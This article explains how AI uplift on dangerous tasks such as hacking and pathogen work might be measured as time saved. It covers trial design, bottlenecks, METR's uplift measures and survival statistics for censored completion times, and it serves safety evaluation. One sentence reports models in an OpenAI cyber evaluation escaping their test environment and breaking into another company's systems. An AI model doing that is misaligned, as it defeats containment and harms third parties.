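# Measuring AI uplift as time saved rather than as new capability

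## What uplift means and which clocks can measure it

AI uplift is the difference between what a person or group can achieve with an AI system and what they can achieve without it. AI companies and government institutes measure it for tasks that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or producing a pathogen, and use the results to help decide how heavily to guard a model. Most of these tests record whether someone completed a task or how good their written answer was, and few record how long it took.

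Suppose an AI system lets someone finish a job in two days that used to take them two weeks. They could already do the job, so a test that measures only whether they complete it would show no uplift. But they get the result twelve days sooner, and could perhaps do several such jobs in the time one used to take. Whether a safety test should count that saving is an open question, and the answer depends partly on which kind of time the system saved.

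### Dangerous capabilities and the comparison without AI

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has, or gives its user, an ability that could cause harm on a very large scale. An early paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), listed nine such abilities, including deception and political strategy. Testing has since concentrated on three domains. In cyberattack, evaluators test whether a model can find weaknesses in software, exploit them and move through a network. In biology, they test whether it can help someone make or obtain a weapon (developers usually group this with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as "CBRN"). In autonomous AI research, they test whether it can build or improve AI systems with little human help. The 2023 paper's description of AI development already included speed, since it covered models that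 could make the people building risky AI much more productive.

A model that answers a virology question correctly adds little danger if a search engine returns the same answer. Evaluators therefore ask what the model adds to the tools people already have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts a capability as significantly dangerous if it lets more people do the harm, or if it makes the harm much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to hide.

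Uplift is thus a counterfactual difference: what people did with AI, minus what those people would have done without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose reporting it as a ratio instead:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people alone

The uplift ratio is performance with AI divided by performance without it, so 1 means no change and 5 means a fivefold improvement. Performance can be measured as accuracy, a quality score or items processed per minute. If people alone score zero, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a flag for a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. Because less time is better, the speed-up factor is time without AI divided by time with it. A task that takes two weeks without AI and two days with it has a speed-up factor of 7.

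Few evaluations calculate uplift as a ratio of times. Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks, and only one, an OpenAI study with 100 participants, includes time among its criteria. The rest use task scores, accuracy, completion and similar measures. Some published multiples are therefore easy to mistake for speedups. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that Anthropic's uplift trials with experts gave 1.82× for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97× for Opus 4.5, but these are ratios of scores for written protocols and don't measure whether anyone worked faster.

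*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents several conflicting uses of "uplift". For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ties the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, while OpenAI has applied it to differences between versions of a model. The guidelines prefer the neutral "treatment effect", because "uplift" suggests improvement and AI sometimes makes people worse or slower. That complaint is fair, but the word has stuck, and it does no harm as long as the change can be negative, with a speed-up factor below 1 meaning that AI slowed people down.

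### Whose uplift

The same model can help one user a great deal and another hardly at all, so evaluators usually distinguish between novices, technically trained people and experts.

Novices get the most attention in biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) notes that developers' safety frameworks, which set out the risks that would trigger stronger safeguards, mostly call for uplift studies on non-experts. For hacking, the assumed skill level can be higher. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that refers to a non-expert for weapons but to a "moderately skilled actor" for cyberattacks, meaning someone with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of the field. Studies use experts when the worry is that AI strengthens people who are already capable. None of the participants are real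 attackers. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run such studies, and they described relying on students, professionals and domain experts as stand-ins, whose motives and constraints are quite unlike an attacker's.

The choice of group also determines what a clock can measure. A novice who would never have finished without AI has no unaided time to put in the fraction. An expert finishes either way, so AI can only change the time, quality or cost of their work. Technically trained people are harder to measure because only some of them finish unaided.

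### Trials and benchmarks

Nobody can do a task for the first time both with and without AI, so researchers use randomised controlled trials. They assign people (or tasks) to two conditions by chance, so that the conditions differ on average only in access to AI. The people without access are the control group. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the usual arrangement, in which one group has a language model, the control group has only the internet, and both have the same fixed time, sometimes weeks, to solve the same task.

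It is hard to keep AI out of the control group. Search engines now include AI-written answers, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that participants may use commercial AI tools after hours. This makes the two groups more alike, which tends to hide uplift. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed also noted that any control group has some technology available, so an estimate of uplift is always relative to that baseline. For example, programmers working "without AI" still have autocomplete.

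A trial on a limited number of people yields an estimate with a confidence interval, which is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports two such estimates. In early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer, so every value in the range is a slowdown. For programmers METR recruited later, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, which fits a modest speed-up, no effect or a slight slowdown. METR considers the later figures unreliable because many keen AI users declined to take part or held back tasks, and the interval doesn't correct for this because it covers only chance variation.

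A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators give to a model, usually with automatic grading and with no human participants. It is quick to repeat on each new model, but a high score is not direct evidence that the model's users would do better or finish sooner.

### Four clocks

"Time saved" can refer to several quantities that are easy to confuse. A hypothetical job makes them easier to distinguish. A technically trained employee has to turn a laboratory's archive of old instrument files into a searchable database, and a manager then takes a day to check the result.

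Without AI, the employee works 60 hours over thirteen days, including weekends, and the manager's check brings the total to fourteen days. With AI, the employee spends four hours on the first day describing the job, answering questions and checking output. Three copies of an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools) run in parallel for two hours each, at a computing cost of $90. The manager checks the database the next day. A skilled professional without AI would have needed 40 hours for the same job.

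| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 14 days | 2 days | 7 |
| Active human time | 60 hours | 4 hours | 15 |
| Human completion time | 40 hours | 40 hours | does not apply |
| Model's running time and cost | none | 6 hours in total, 2 on the clock; $90 | does not apply |

Elapsed time is the calendar or clock time from start to finish, including waiting. It determines how soon a harmful result could arrive and how long a defender has to react. It also depends on every step that AI leaves unchanged, and a slow one is a bottleneck that limits the speedup. If the manager took a week over the check instead of a day, the totals would be 20 days and 8 days, and the factor would drop from 7 to 2.5, even though the employee and the AI worked exactly as before.

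Active human time counts only the hours a person spends working on a task, and it determines how many such tasks one person can take on. Cutting it from 60 hours per task to four raises what a person can do in a 40-hour week from two thirds of a task to ten tasks, provided the manager can keep up. Active time is probably the hardest of the quantities to record. Some programmers in METR's later experiment had trouble reporting their time because they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. In an analysis of its own staff's sessions with a coding agent, METR (2026) avoided this problem by counting each ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message, and counting it only once even if several agents were running.

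Human completion time is how long a skilled person takes to do a task without AI, and evaluators use it to measure the task's difficulty. It stays at 40 hours however good the AI becomes. It differs from the employee's own 60 hours because she is less skilled than the professional whose time is used as the measure. A model's "time horizon" is the human completion time of tasks at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects many readers' interpretation of it as the length of time a model can run by itself. Human completion time also doesn't measure the volume of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could split them up.

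The model's own running time is usually short. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, but it does not publish exact figures because they vary so much with the company hosting the model and the agent's setup. Cost should be considered alongside running time, because the money available for computing limits how many copies someone can run at once.

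A ratio can mislead when its numerator and denominator come from different clocks. Dividing forty professional hours by two hours of running time gives a factor of 20, but leaves out the employee's four hours and the manager's day. METR's analysis of its staff divided an experienced engineer's estimated hours by the staff's active time. For the database job, that method gives 40 ÷ 4 = 10, while the employee's own record gives 15. METR expects its factor to overstate the saving for its staff, because they are specialists who would do their own work faster than a generic engineer. For someone less skilled than the engineer, the factor would understate the saving. This one job therefore supports a claim of 7, 10, 15 or 20 times faster. In a post on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that converting them into a real speed-up for researchers would require recording how long people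 spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing by hand.

All of these factors rest on the assumption that the finished work is equally good with and without AI, which may not be true. Some programmers in METR's later experiment said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they had AI.

### Why pass/fail became the default

A pass/fail score records only whether a person or model completed a task within the time allowed. Part of its appeal is that it can cost less than timing people, who have to be hired. In its May 2024 evaluation update, AISI (2024) recorded whether models complied with harmful requests, answered correctly and completed tasks, and it used a language model for part of the grading. The forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that timing engineers on fifty one-hour tasks with AI would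 cost about $10,000 for each new model, and perhaps ten times that for experts in valuable fields. Those sums are small for a leading AI company, so money can't be the only reason for using pass/fail scores. Unaided times for comparison are harder to get, because people are increasingly unwilling to work without AI.

Yes-or-no capability tests were also attractive because their results were easy to connect to a decision about release. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how companies had relied on the argument that if an AI can't do dangerous things, it must be safe to release. When a model fails outright, speed hardly matters.

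Even so, a pass/fail score depends on the deadline. If the employee has one week for her database, she fails without AI and passes with it, which looks like a new ability, but if she has three weeks, she passes both times, which looks like no uplift. Published results often omit the deadline. One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that company reports leave readers guessing about basic facts: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

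Some researchers in the field also object to the yes-or-no format. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends that uplift studies describe how AI changes what people do rather than test for a single binary result. Reporting only a speed-up factor would be open to much the same criticism.

Pass/fail scoring has become less useful mainly because models now pass. Transformer reports that by September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models undergoing one of its own cyber evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into another company's systems. Models like these often no longer fail, so a model that completes the same tasks in a tenth of the time another takes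 gets the same mark.

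## When saved time amounts to a new capability, and when it does not

A tenfold saving in time matters for safety if an attacker would otherwise have run out of time, money or patience, or would have carried out fewer attacks. Otherwise, it may not matter at all.

### One task, several deadlines

Suppose a task takes a team 24 days, but the opportunity to use the result closes after 10, perhaps because the target repairs the weakness by then. To finish in time, the team needs AI to make it at least 2.4 times as fast. Doubling its speed brings the time down to 12 days, which is still too late, but tripling it brings the time down to 8 days, and the team succeeds.

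Real teams vary, so the full picture is a curve that gives the chance of finishing by each date. A pass/fail result is one reading from that curve, at one deadline. Write F(d) for the chance that a team without AI finishes within d days. If AI speeds up every team by the same factor s, the chance with AI is:

F_AI(d) = F(s × d)

Take five hypothetical teams. Four of them would need 8, 16, 24 and 36 days without AI, and the fifth would never finish.

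| Deadline | Without AI | Twice as fast | Three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1 of 5 finish | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 20 days | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 60 days | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

A threefold speed-up triples the number of successes when the deadline is ten days but adds none when it is sixty. Whether a pass/fail test finds any uplift therefore depends on the deadline, as it did for the employee's database. The fifth team fails at every deadline, with or without the speed-up.

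How much weight to give the short deadline depends on the defences the attacker faces. The security writer Winn Schwartau's rule is that protection should hold an intruder up for longer than it takes to detect the intruder and respond (P > D + R). In his example of a jewellery-store robbery, detection and response together take 121 seconds, so a window that takes three minutes to break would satisfy the rule. Although the robbers could always have broken the glass, a tool that gets them through it in 90 seconds would give them 31 seconds inside before the police arrive.

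Software defenders are also in a race with attackers when they repair a flaw that has become public. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security specialists Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argue that defenders can no longer assume they will have time to repair it. They think an AI agent is useful to an attacker if it excels in any one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication, even if it isn't better than a human hacker at everything.

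*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) applies the comparison to society as a whole. If consequential AI changes reach deployment at shorter intervals than people need to assess each one and respond adequately, there is a timing mismatch. A mismatch does not necessarily leave new behaviour uncontrolled. Existing restrictions may already cover it, just as a safe that takes an hour to open limits what the robbers gain from their fast tool. The developer may also hold the system back until better controls are ready. Nor does a mismatch necessarily widen the gap between capability and control, which depends on how large each change is and how much each response achieves.

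Money and patience work like deadlines. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, give a simple formula for what an attack is worth to a criminal who wants to make money:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the weakness and developing the attack

Carlini and colleagues treat the attacker's time and money as interchangeable, so a faster attack is a cheaper one. Suppose a program has 10,000 users, a criminal could make $2 from each, and preparing the attack costs $30,000. The criminal would lose $10,000, so he leaves the program alone. If AI halves the cost, the same attack makes a profit of $5,000. The criminal could already have carried it out, but had no reason to. Carlini and colleagues think the lack of profit has protected a lot of obscure software. A program with a thousandth of the users of a popular one is easier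 to attack, but not a thousand times easier.

### Where speed does not help

The fifth team in the table would gain nothing from working a hundred times faster. Some people lack a skill or a material that no amount of time will supply, so a speed-up factor is irrelevant to them. These people are hard for an evaluator to identify, because someone who fails a two-week test gets the same score whether they needed three weeks or would never have succeeded.

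The same uncertainty applies to models that take a test alone. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. They cite a model that exploited 5% of one type of software flaw in a benchmark, and 71% at the first attempt after other researchers gave it better tools. A failed test is therefore only weak evidence that a model would fail however long it tried.

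Another objection is that a harmless task stays harmless when it is done faster. Nobody is in more danger because an employee can put a laboratory's archive into a database in two days instead of fourteen. An evaluator who averaged speed-up factors over many ordinary office tasks could get a large average that has no bearing on safety. The best reply is that dangerous projects contain plenty of ordinary work, but this only justifies timing the steps that hold up a harmful project.

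Bottlenecks are the most quantifiable part of the case against scoring time. Consider a job that takes 100 hours, of which 60 are computer work and 40 are unavoidable waiting. AI makes the computer work ten times faster. The job then takes 6 + 40 = 46 hours, and the speed-up factor for the whole is 100 ÷ 46, or about 2.2. Making the computer work a hundred times faster would bring the total only to 40.6 hours. Even if it took no time at all, the waiting would remain, so the factor can't exceed 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the job by a factor s,

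overall speed-up factor = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, and it means that meeting a deadline can require a much larger speed-up than it first appears. Suppose the 24-day task has the same proportions, with 14.4 days of computer work and 9.6 days of waiting. To finish within 10 days, the team has to cut the computer work to 0.4 days, so AI must make it 36 times faster, rather than the 2.4 times that would be enough if AI sped up the whole task. If the waiting alone took 11 days, no speed-up of the computer work would be enough. Even a large, correctly measured speed-up on one step is therefore little evidence that the whole project will meet its deadline.

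This objection is strongest in biology. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who names "data, the speed of the physical world, and intrinsic complexity" as the main obstacles to applying intelligence there. The evidence on biological risk is consistent with this. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds a large uplift in what people can find out, though existing tests can no longer measure it well because scores are near the maximum. It finds a low and uncertain uplift in completing a whole project. Slow laboratory steps could explain some of that gap, but so could a lack of practical skill, and each explanation would need a different test.

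AI can sometimes push the factor past the cap by removing waiting that was assumed to be unavoidable. If the 40 hours consist of four ten-hour waits, two of them for runs that fail, then AI that prevents the failures cuts the waiting to 20 hours. With the computer work at six hours, the job takes 26 hours and the factor rises to 3.8. The cap also applies only to elapsed time. If the person is needed just for the computer work, her active time falls from 60 hours per job to six, so she can run ten jobs with the effort that one used to take, provided there is enough equipment for the waits to overlap.

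### When people change what they do

The calculations so far assume that people do the same task with AI as without it. In practice they switch to whatever AI has made cheap, and this makes "how much faster?" ambiguous. In a note of May 2026, METR separates three measures of uplift:

- Uplift on old tasks is the speed-up factor for the work that a person would have done without AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is the speed-up factor for the work that the person does now that AI is available.
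- Uplift in value is the value of what the person produces with AI divided by the value of what they produced before.

Under some simplifying assumptions, uplift on old tasks is at most uplift in value, which is at most uplift on new tasks.

METR gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, a document and a code change each take her an hour, and she does four of each. AI halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up documents, and she switches to four documents and eight code changes.

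The old day's work would take her six hours with AI, so the uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5. Her uplift in value must lie between these two figures, as long as doing 10% more of everything is worth 10% more to her.

The lower limit is 1.33 times the value of her old output. With AI, she could have kept the old mix of work and used the two spare hours to do more of it, producing 1.33 times as much of everything. She chose a different mix, so that mix must be worth at least as much. The upper limit is 1.5 times the value of her old output. Before AI, she could have completed two thirds of the new mix in eight hours. She chose to produce four documents and four code changes instead, so those must be worth at least two thirds of what she produces now.

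Where the true figure falls between the limits depends on how well code changes can substitute for documents. METR calculates an uplift in value of 1.41 for an engineer whose work is valued at the square root of the product of documents and code changes. The limits are close together here because AI only slightly changed how long the two tasks take relative to each other. In another of METR's examples, AI cuts a code change from five hours to one, and the three measures are further apart, at 1.67, 2.24 and 3.

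Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove the inequality for any number of tasks, using a result that economists developed for measuring the cost of living. They also describe the case in which the upper limit is useless, the "Cadillac task", which a person never did before because it took too long but does a lot now that AI has made it quick. One of the two began using a coding agent to build personal apps once a model could produce a working app in one go. Each app would once have taken him months and now takes minutes, so the uplift on new tasks is enormous. But he hadn't been building apps before, which Cunningham and Whitfill take as evidence that they were never worth much to him. For tasks like this, the uplift on new tasks can exceed the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor.

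A survey by METR (2026) of 349 technical workers fits this account. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI. METR suggests that one reason for the difference is that people switch to quick, low-value tasks. The answers are respondents' own impressions, so they are weak evidence of how much speed or value actually increased.

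The inequality also depends on people knowing where AI helps them. An engineer who overestimates how much AI helps may switch to tasks that it barely speeds up, and her uplift on new tasks could then be lower than her uplift on old ones. METR mentions other factors that could reverse the inequality, such as people spending time on a tool now because they expect to benefit later.

### From an attacker's gain to a victim's loss

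An attacker with limited hours also chooses what to work on, so the inequality should apply to attackers too. But it limits only the attacker's gain, and harm to other people can behave quite differently.

A hypothetical criminal works 40 hours a week, and each attack takes 20 hours. Attacking a large company brings in $2,000 and costs the company $3,000, while attacking a small business brings in only $500 and costs the business $20,000 in lost work. Without AI, the criminal attacks two large companies a week, gaining $4,000 and doing $6,000 of damage. AI then cuts the time to attack a small business to one hour but doesn't help with large companies. The criminal switches to 40 small businesses a week, gaining $20,000 and doing $800,000 of damage.

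| Measure | Factor |
|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 1 |
| Uplift in value to the criminal | 5 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 20 |
| Increase in damage to victims | 133 |

The first three figures are in the order that METR predicts, but the damage is far above the range. It could also have fallen below the range: if each small business lost only $100, perhaps because the criminal just borrowed its computers, the weekly damage would drop from $6,000 to $4,000. Cadillac tasks are a reason to discount claims about productivity, but not claims about harm. An app that nobody bothered to build before was probably not worth much, whereas an attack that nobody bothered to carry out may have been unprofitable for the attacker and still ruinous for the victim.

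The proof also assumes that value grows in proportion to the work done, but in many harmful projects it doesn't. Half an attack may achieve nothing. In the 24-day example, a speed-up factor of 1.33 gives 18 days, which is too late, so the uplift on old tasks brings no gain. A factor of 3 makes the worthless result valuable. The ratio of values is then infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a sign of a new capability, although the uplift on new tasks is only 3.

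The analogy also leaves out new attackers. METR's analysis covers one person with a fixed amount of time, but attacks that take less time may attract people who weren't attackers before. No individual's speed-up factor includes the harm these people add to the total.

Records of AI use can mislead evaluators because people choose which jobs to bring to the AI. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that the chatbot Claude raises productivity by about 17%. The estimate combines the share of work for which people use Claude, about 11%, with an 80% time saving on the requests they make. METR suspects that the figure is too high, because people bring a chatbot the particular jobs it is good at, and the rest of their work in the same category may gain much less. Evaluators who read the logs of malicious users would have the same problem, since they would see the steps for which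 an attacker wanted help from AI but not those the attacker did by hand or gave up on.

### Judging a model by the cost of an attack

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a measure based on bottlenecks. They argue that the main danger of AI in hacking is a "cost collapse" in the stages that have always been slow, expensive or highly skilled, which used to restrict complex attacks to well-resourced groups. They therefore recommend that evaluators identify these stages in realistic attacks and test how far a model lowers the cost of each. The measures include time to completion compared with people or older tools, the success rate, how much expertise the user still needs, and whether the model can repeat the work against many targets. The evaluator then combines them into a score for the expected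 change in cost.

To find which stages of an attack take the most resources, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten security experts at Google about thirteen historical attacks. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money each stage would take a colleague of median skill without AI. The researchers call a stage a bottleneck if it takes at least a tenth of the total, whether or not AI can speed it up. Preparing the means of attack was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen cases and took an average of 36% of the resources in those nine. Gathering information about the target was a bottleneck in seven and took an average of 19% in those seven.

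These shares limit the total saving, much as waiting time does. If AI made a stage with 36% of the cost free, the attack would still cost 64% of what it did before, a reduction by a factor of about 1.6. A collapse in cost would need savings in several stages at once. The estimates are rough, since they come from a few experts, and the researchers call such judgements subjective.

Rodriguez and colleagues tried their framework on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that is now long out of date. It solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges, with a limit of 30 commands for each. They concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale, and did not enable breakthroughs. But the published scores are success rates, which don't show how long the model took or what it saved. The trial therefore shows how to choose stages better than it shows how to measure the time and resources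 an attack takes.

METR's inequality shows a further weakness in the proposal. Rodriguez and colleagues want evaluators to track the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists measure inflation. A basket of attacks from before AI measures uplift on old tasks, so it would tend to understate what attackers gain by switching to other attacks, and it might omit the attacks on obscure software that Carlini and colleagues worry about. Rodriguez and colleagues intend to update the basket as attackers change their methods, but they can do so only after someone has seen or predicted the new attacks, which is late for a test meant to inform decisions before a model's release.

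### Speed or novelty

Some people who worry about the worst outcomes think the greatest danger lies in knowledge that doesn't exist yet, and that making existing methods easier is a smaller problem. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* points out that nobody currently knows how to build a biological weapon that would kill everyone, and compares this with 1900, when nuclear winter was impossible because nobody could build nuclear weapons. On this view, studies should focus on new discoveries rather than savings in time or money, and should test experts, who are best placed to use a discovery.

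This distinction goes back at least to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), in which Sandbrink expected language models mainly to give more people access to existing abilities, and specialised biological design tools mainly to raise the ceiling of harm that sophisticated groups could cause. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI models can now generate designs for novel pathogens, and generative AI has for the first time designed a complete viral genome, for a virus that infects bacteria and not people. Chat interfaces are also making such tools easier to use. The report considers it unclear how this changes the overall risk, particularly how the effect on novices compares with that on experts.

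Measuring time saved can capture some new capabilities, because new knowledge usually comes from a search, and searches take time. Rodriguez and colleagues note that finding a previously unknown software flaw can take an expert months. If AI cuts that to days, the expert finds flaws that nobody would otherwise have found that year. A study that showed experts getting much faster at the slow steps of research could therefore be an early warning of new discoveries, well before a pass/fail test on novices showed any effect.

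A speed-up factor can't express discoveries that no person would have made in any realistic amount of time, because there is no unaided time to divide by. Evaluators have to look directly at what the model or the expert has produced. Lower costs also matter little to attackers who already have plenty of money. Carlini and colleagues left governments out of their analysis partly for this reason, since a state that attempts a sophisticated attack already has the resources it needs. Barnett and Thiergart think even such actors would put serious effort into an AI system if it offered them either novel abilities or large enough savings.

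Saved time also matters after an expert has discovered something new, because the danger then depends on how long the next person needs to repeat it and how much skill that takes. In Sandbrink's worst case, design tools make greater harm possible, and language models then put it within reach of many more people. Evaluators can't time the original discovery against a human baseline, but they can time the repetition with a safe substitute for the dangerous task.

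## How to compute a speed-up when many people never finish

To compute a speed-up factor, you need completion times with and without AI, but in trials of hard tasks most people run out of time. Suppose twenty people attempt a task with an eight-hour limit, and ten of them, chosen at random, get AI.

- Without AI, two people finish, at 2 and 4 hours.
- With AI, six people finish, at 2, 4, 6, 7, 7 and 8 hours.

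The average completion time is unknown for both groups. Someone still working at the end might have needed nine hours or ninety, or might never have succeeded. Statisticians call such a time censored, meaning the trial gives only a lower bound for it, in this case eight hours.

Averaging only the people who finished can make AI look slower even when it helps more people finish. Here, the average is 3 hours without AI and 5.7 hours with it, although six people finished with AI and only two without. The two fastest people with AI took the same times as the two without it. The average with AI is higher only because it includes four slower people, and nobody comparable to them finished in the other group.

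Random assignment makes the two groups of ten alike on average, but the two people who finish in one group aren't necessarily comparable with the six who finish in the other. Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare only the patients who have survived so far. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* describes this as a loss of randomisation over time.

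The error can also favour AI. Suppose five people finish without AI, at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 hours, and only two finish with it, at 2 and 3 hours, because the other eight followed bad advice. The finishers' averages are 5 and 2.5 hours, so AI seems to have doubled people's speed, even though it reduced the number who finished from five to two.

Published speed comparisons often cover finishers only. In a trial by the research institute RAND, novices who completed a hacking challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). In a hacking contest covered in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, teams with AI solved the easiest challenges more than twice as often as teams without AI. But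 among all teams that solved at least one challenge, those with AI were slightly slower on average.

### The completion curve and the restricted mean

A better starting point is the completion curve, the share of each group that has finished by each hour.

| By hour | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | 20% | 30% |
| 7 | 20% | 50% |
| 8 | 20% | 60% |

Counting is enough here because everyone stayed to the end. When some people leave early, researchers use the Kaplan-Meier method, named after two statisticians. At each time when someone finishes, they calculate the share of people still working who did not finish then, and they multiply these shares together:

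S(t) = product of (1 − number finishing ÷ number still working), over all completion times up to t

completion curve = 1 − S(t)

For the AI group, S(8) = 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 5/7 × 4/5 = 0.4, so 60% have finished. If one person without AI goes home ill after three hours, only eight people are still working when the second person finishes at four hours. Then S(4) = 9/10 × 7/8 = 0.79, so an estimated 21% have finished. Counting the ill person as a failure would give 20%, and leaving her out would give 22%.

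The method assumes that people who leave would have done as well as those who stay. That is reasonable when people leave because of illness, but some leave because they are stuck. Counting everyone who leaves as a non-finisher avoids the assumption, but it understates how many could have succeeded. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in the main analysis of its laboratory trial.

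To turn the curve into an average time, researchers choose a cut-off and count everyone who hasn't finished at the cut-off:

restricted mean time = average of (completion time or cut-off, whichever is smaller)

With a cut-off of eight hours, the calculation for the two groups is:

without AI: (2 + 4 + 8 × 8) ÷ 10 = 7.0 hours

with AI: (2 + 4 + 6 + 7 + 7 + 8 + 4 × 8) ÷ 10 = 6.6 hours

AI saves 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes, per person. The saving also equals the area between the two completion curves. The curves coincide until hour six, then differ by 10 percentage points for the next hour and by 30 for the last hour, so the area is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 hours.

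In *Restricted mean survival time*, Royston and Parmar (2013) describe the measure of that name as life expectancy up to a chosen date, since the event in medicine is usually death. In an uplift trial, it is the average time people take to finish, with anyone still unfinished at the cut-off counted as taking until then. Hong and colleagues used it this way for their laboratory tasks.

The restricted mean includes everyone, so it removes the bias from counting only finishers. But it describes only the first eight hours. The eight people who failed without AI each count as eight hours, even if they would have needed eighty. The full saving could be much larger than 24 minutes, or AI could even be slower, depending on what would have happened after eight hours.

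Unlike a pass/fail score, the restricted mean depends on how quickly people finish. If the four extra people in the AI group had each finished after one hour, the pass/fail score would still have been six of ten, but the restricted mean would have been 4.2 hours and the saving 2.8 hours instead of 0.4.

### Why the hazard ratio is a poor substitute

Medical trials usually report a hazard ratio instead. The hazard is the chance of finishing at a given moment for someone who is still working:

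hazard = number finishing in a short interval ÷ number still working at its start

hazard ratio = hazard with AI ÷ hazard without AI

A ratio above 1 means that people with AI who have not yet finished are finishing at a higher rate than those without it. In the worked example, the hazards are equal at hours two and four, so the ratio is 1. After that, nobody finishes without AI, and the ratio has no finite value. The standard statistical model assumes a constant ratio, and here it gives a little over 3, which does not describe either half of the trial. Even if the ratio were constant at 3, that would not generally mean that people finish in a third of the time.

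A subtler difficulty is that the people still working in the two groups become less comparable as time passes. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* traces this point to an influential 2010 commentary by Hernán. Suppose each group has 50 quick people and 50 slow ones. Without AI, a quick person has a 40% chance of finishing in any hour and a slow person has a 5% chance, and AI doubles both chances.

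| Hour | Hazard without AI | Hazard with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22.5% | 45.0% | 2.0 |
| Second | 18.5% | 22.7% | 1.2 |
| Third | 15.0% | 13.3% | 0.9 |

AI still doubles each person's chance of finishing in the third hour, but it seems to slow people down because only two quick people are left in the AI group, compared with 18 in the other. Royston and Parmar conclude that the hazard ratio cannot be recommended as a general measure of a treatment's effect. The case against using it is at least as strong for uplift trials, where skill varies widely and AI may help more at some stages than at others.

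### What the uplift ratio hides

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend dividing performance with AI by performance without it, partly because the ratio has no units. They say this makes results comparable across tasks and studies that measure performance differently. The worked example gives three such ratios, with times inverted so that a shorter time counts as better performance.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
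|---|---|---|---|
| People who finish | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 |
| Restricted mean time | 7.0 hours | 6.6 hours | 1.06 |
| Average time of finishers | 3.0 hours | 5.7 hours | 0.53 |

The third is wrong as a measure of uplift. The first two are both correct, and they differ because they measure different things. A table that put a 3 from one study beside a 1.06 from another would suggest a difference between the AI systems when there might be none.

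A ratio of completions is also hard to interpret when few people finish without AI. If AI raises completions from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, the ratio is 3, the same as for a rise from 20 to 60, although the first change adds 2 completions per hundred people and the second adds 40. The small baseline makes the ratio unstable too. In the first example, one more completion in a control group of 100 would have halved the ratio to 1.5.

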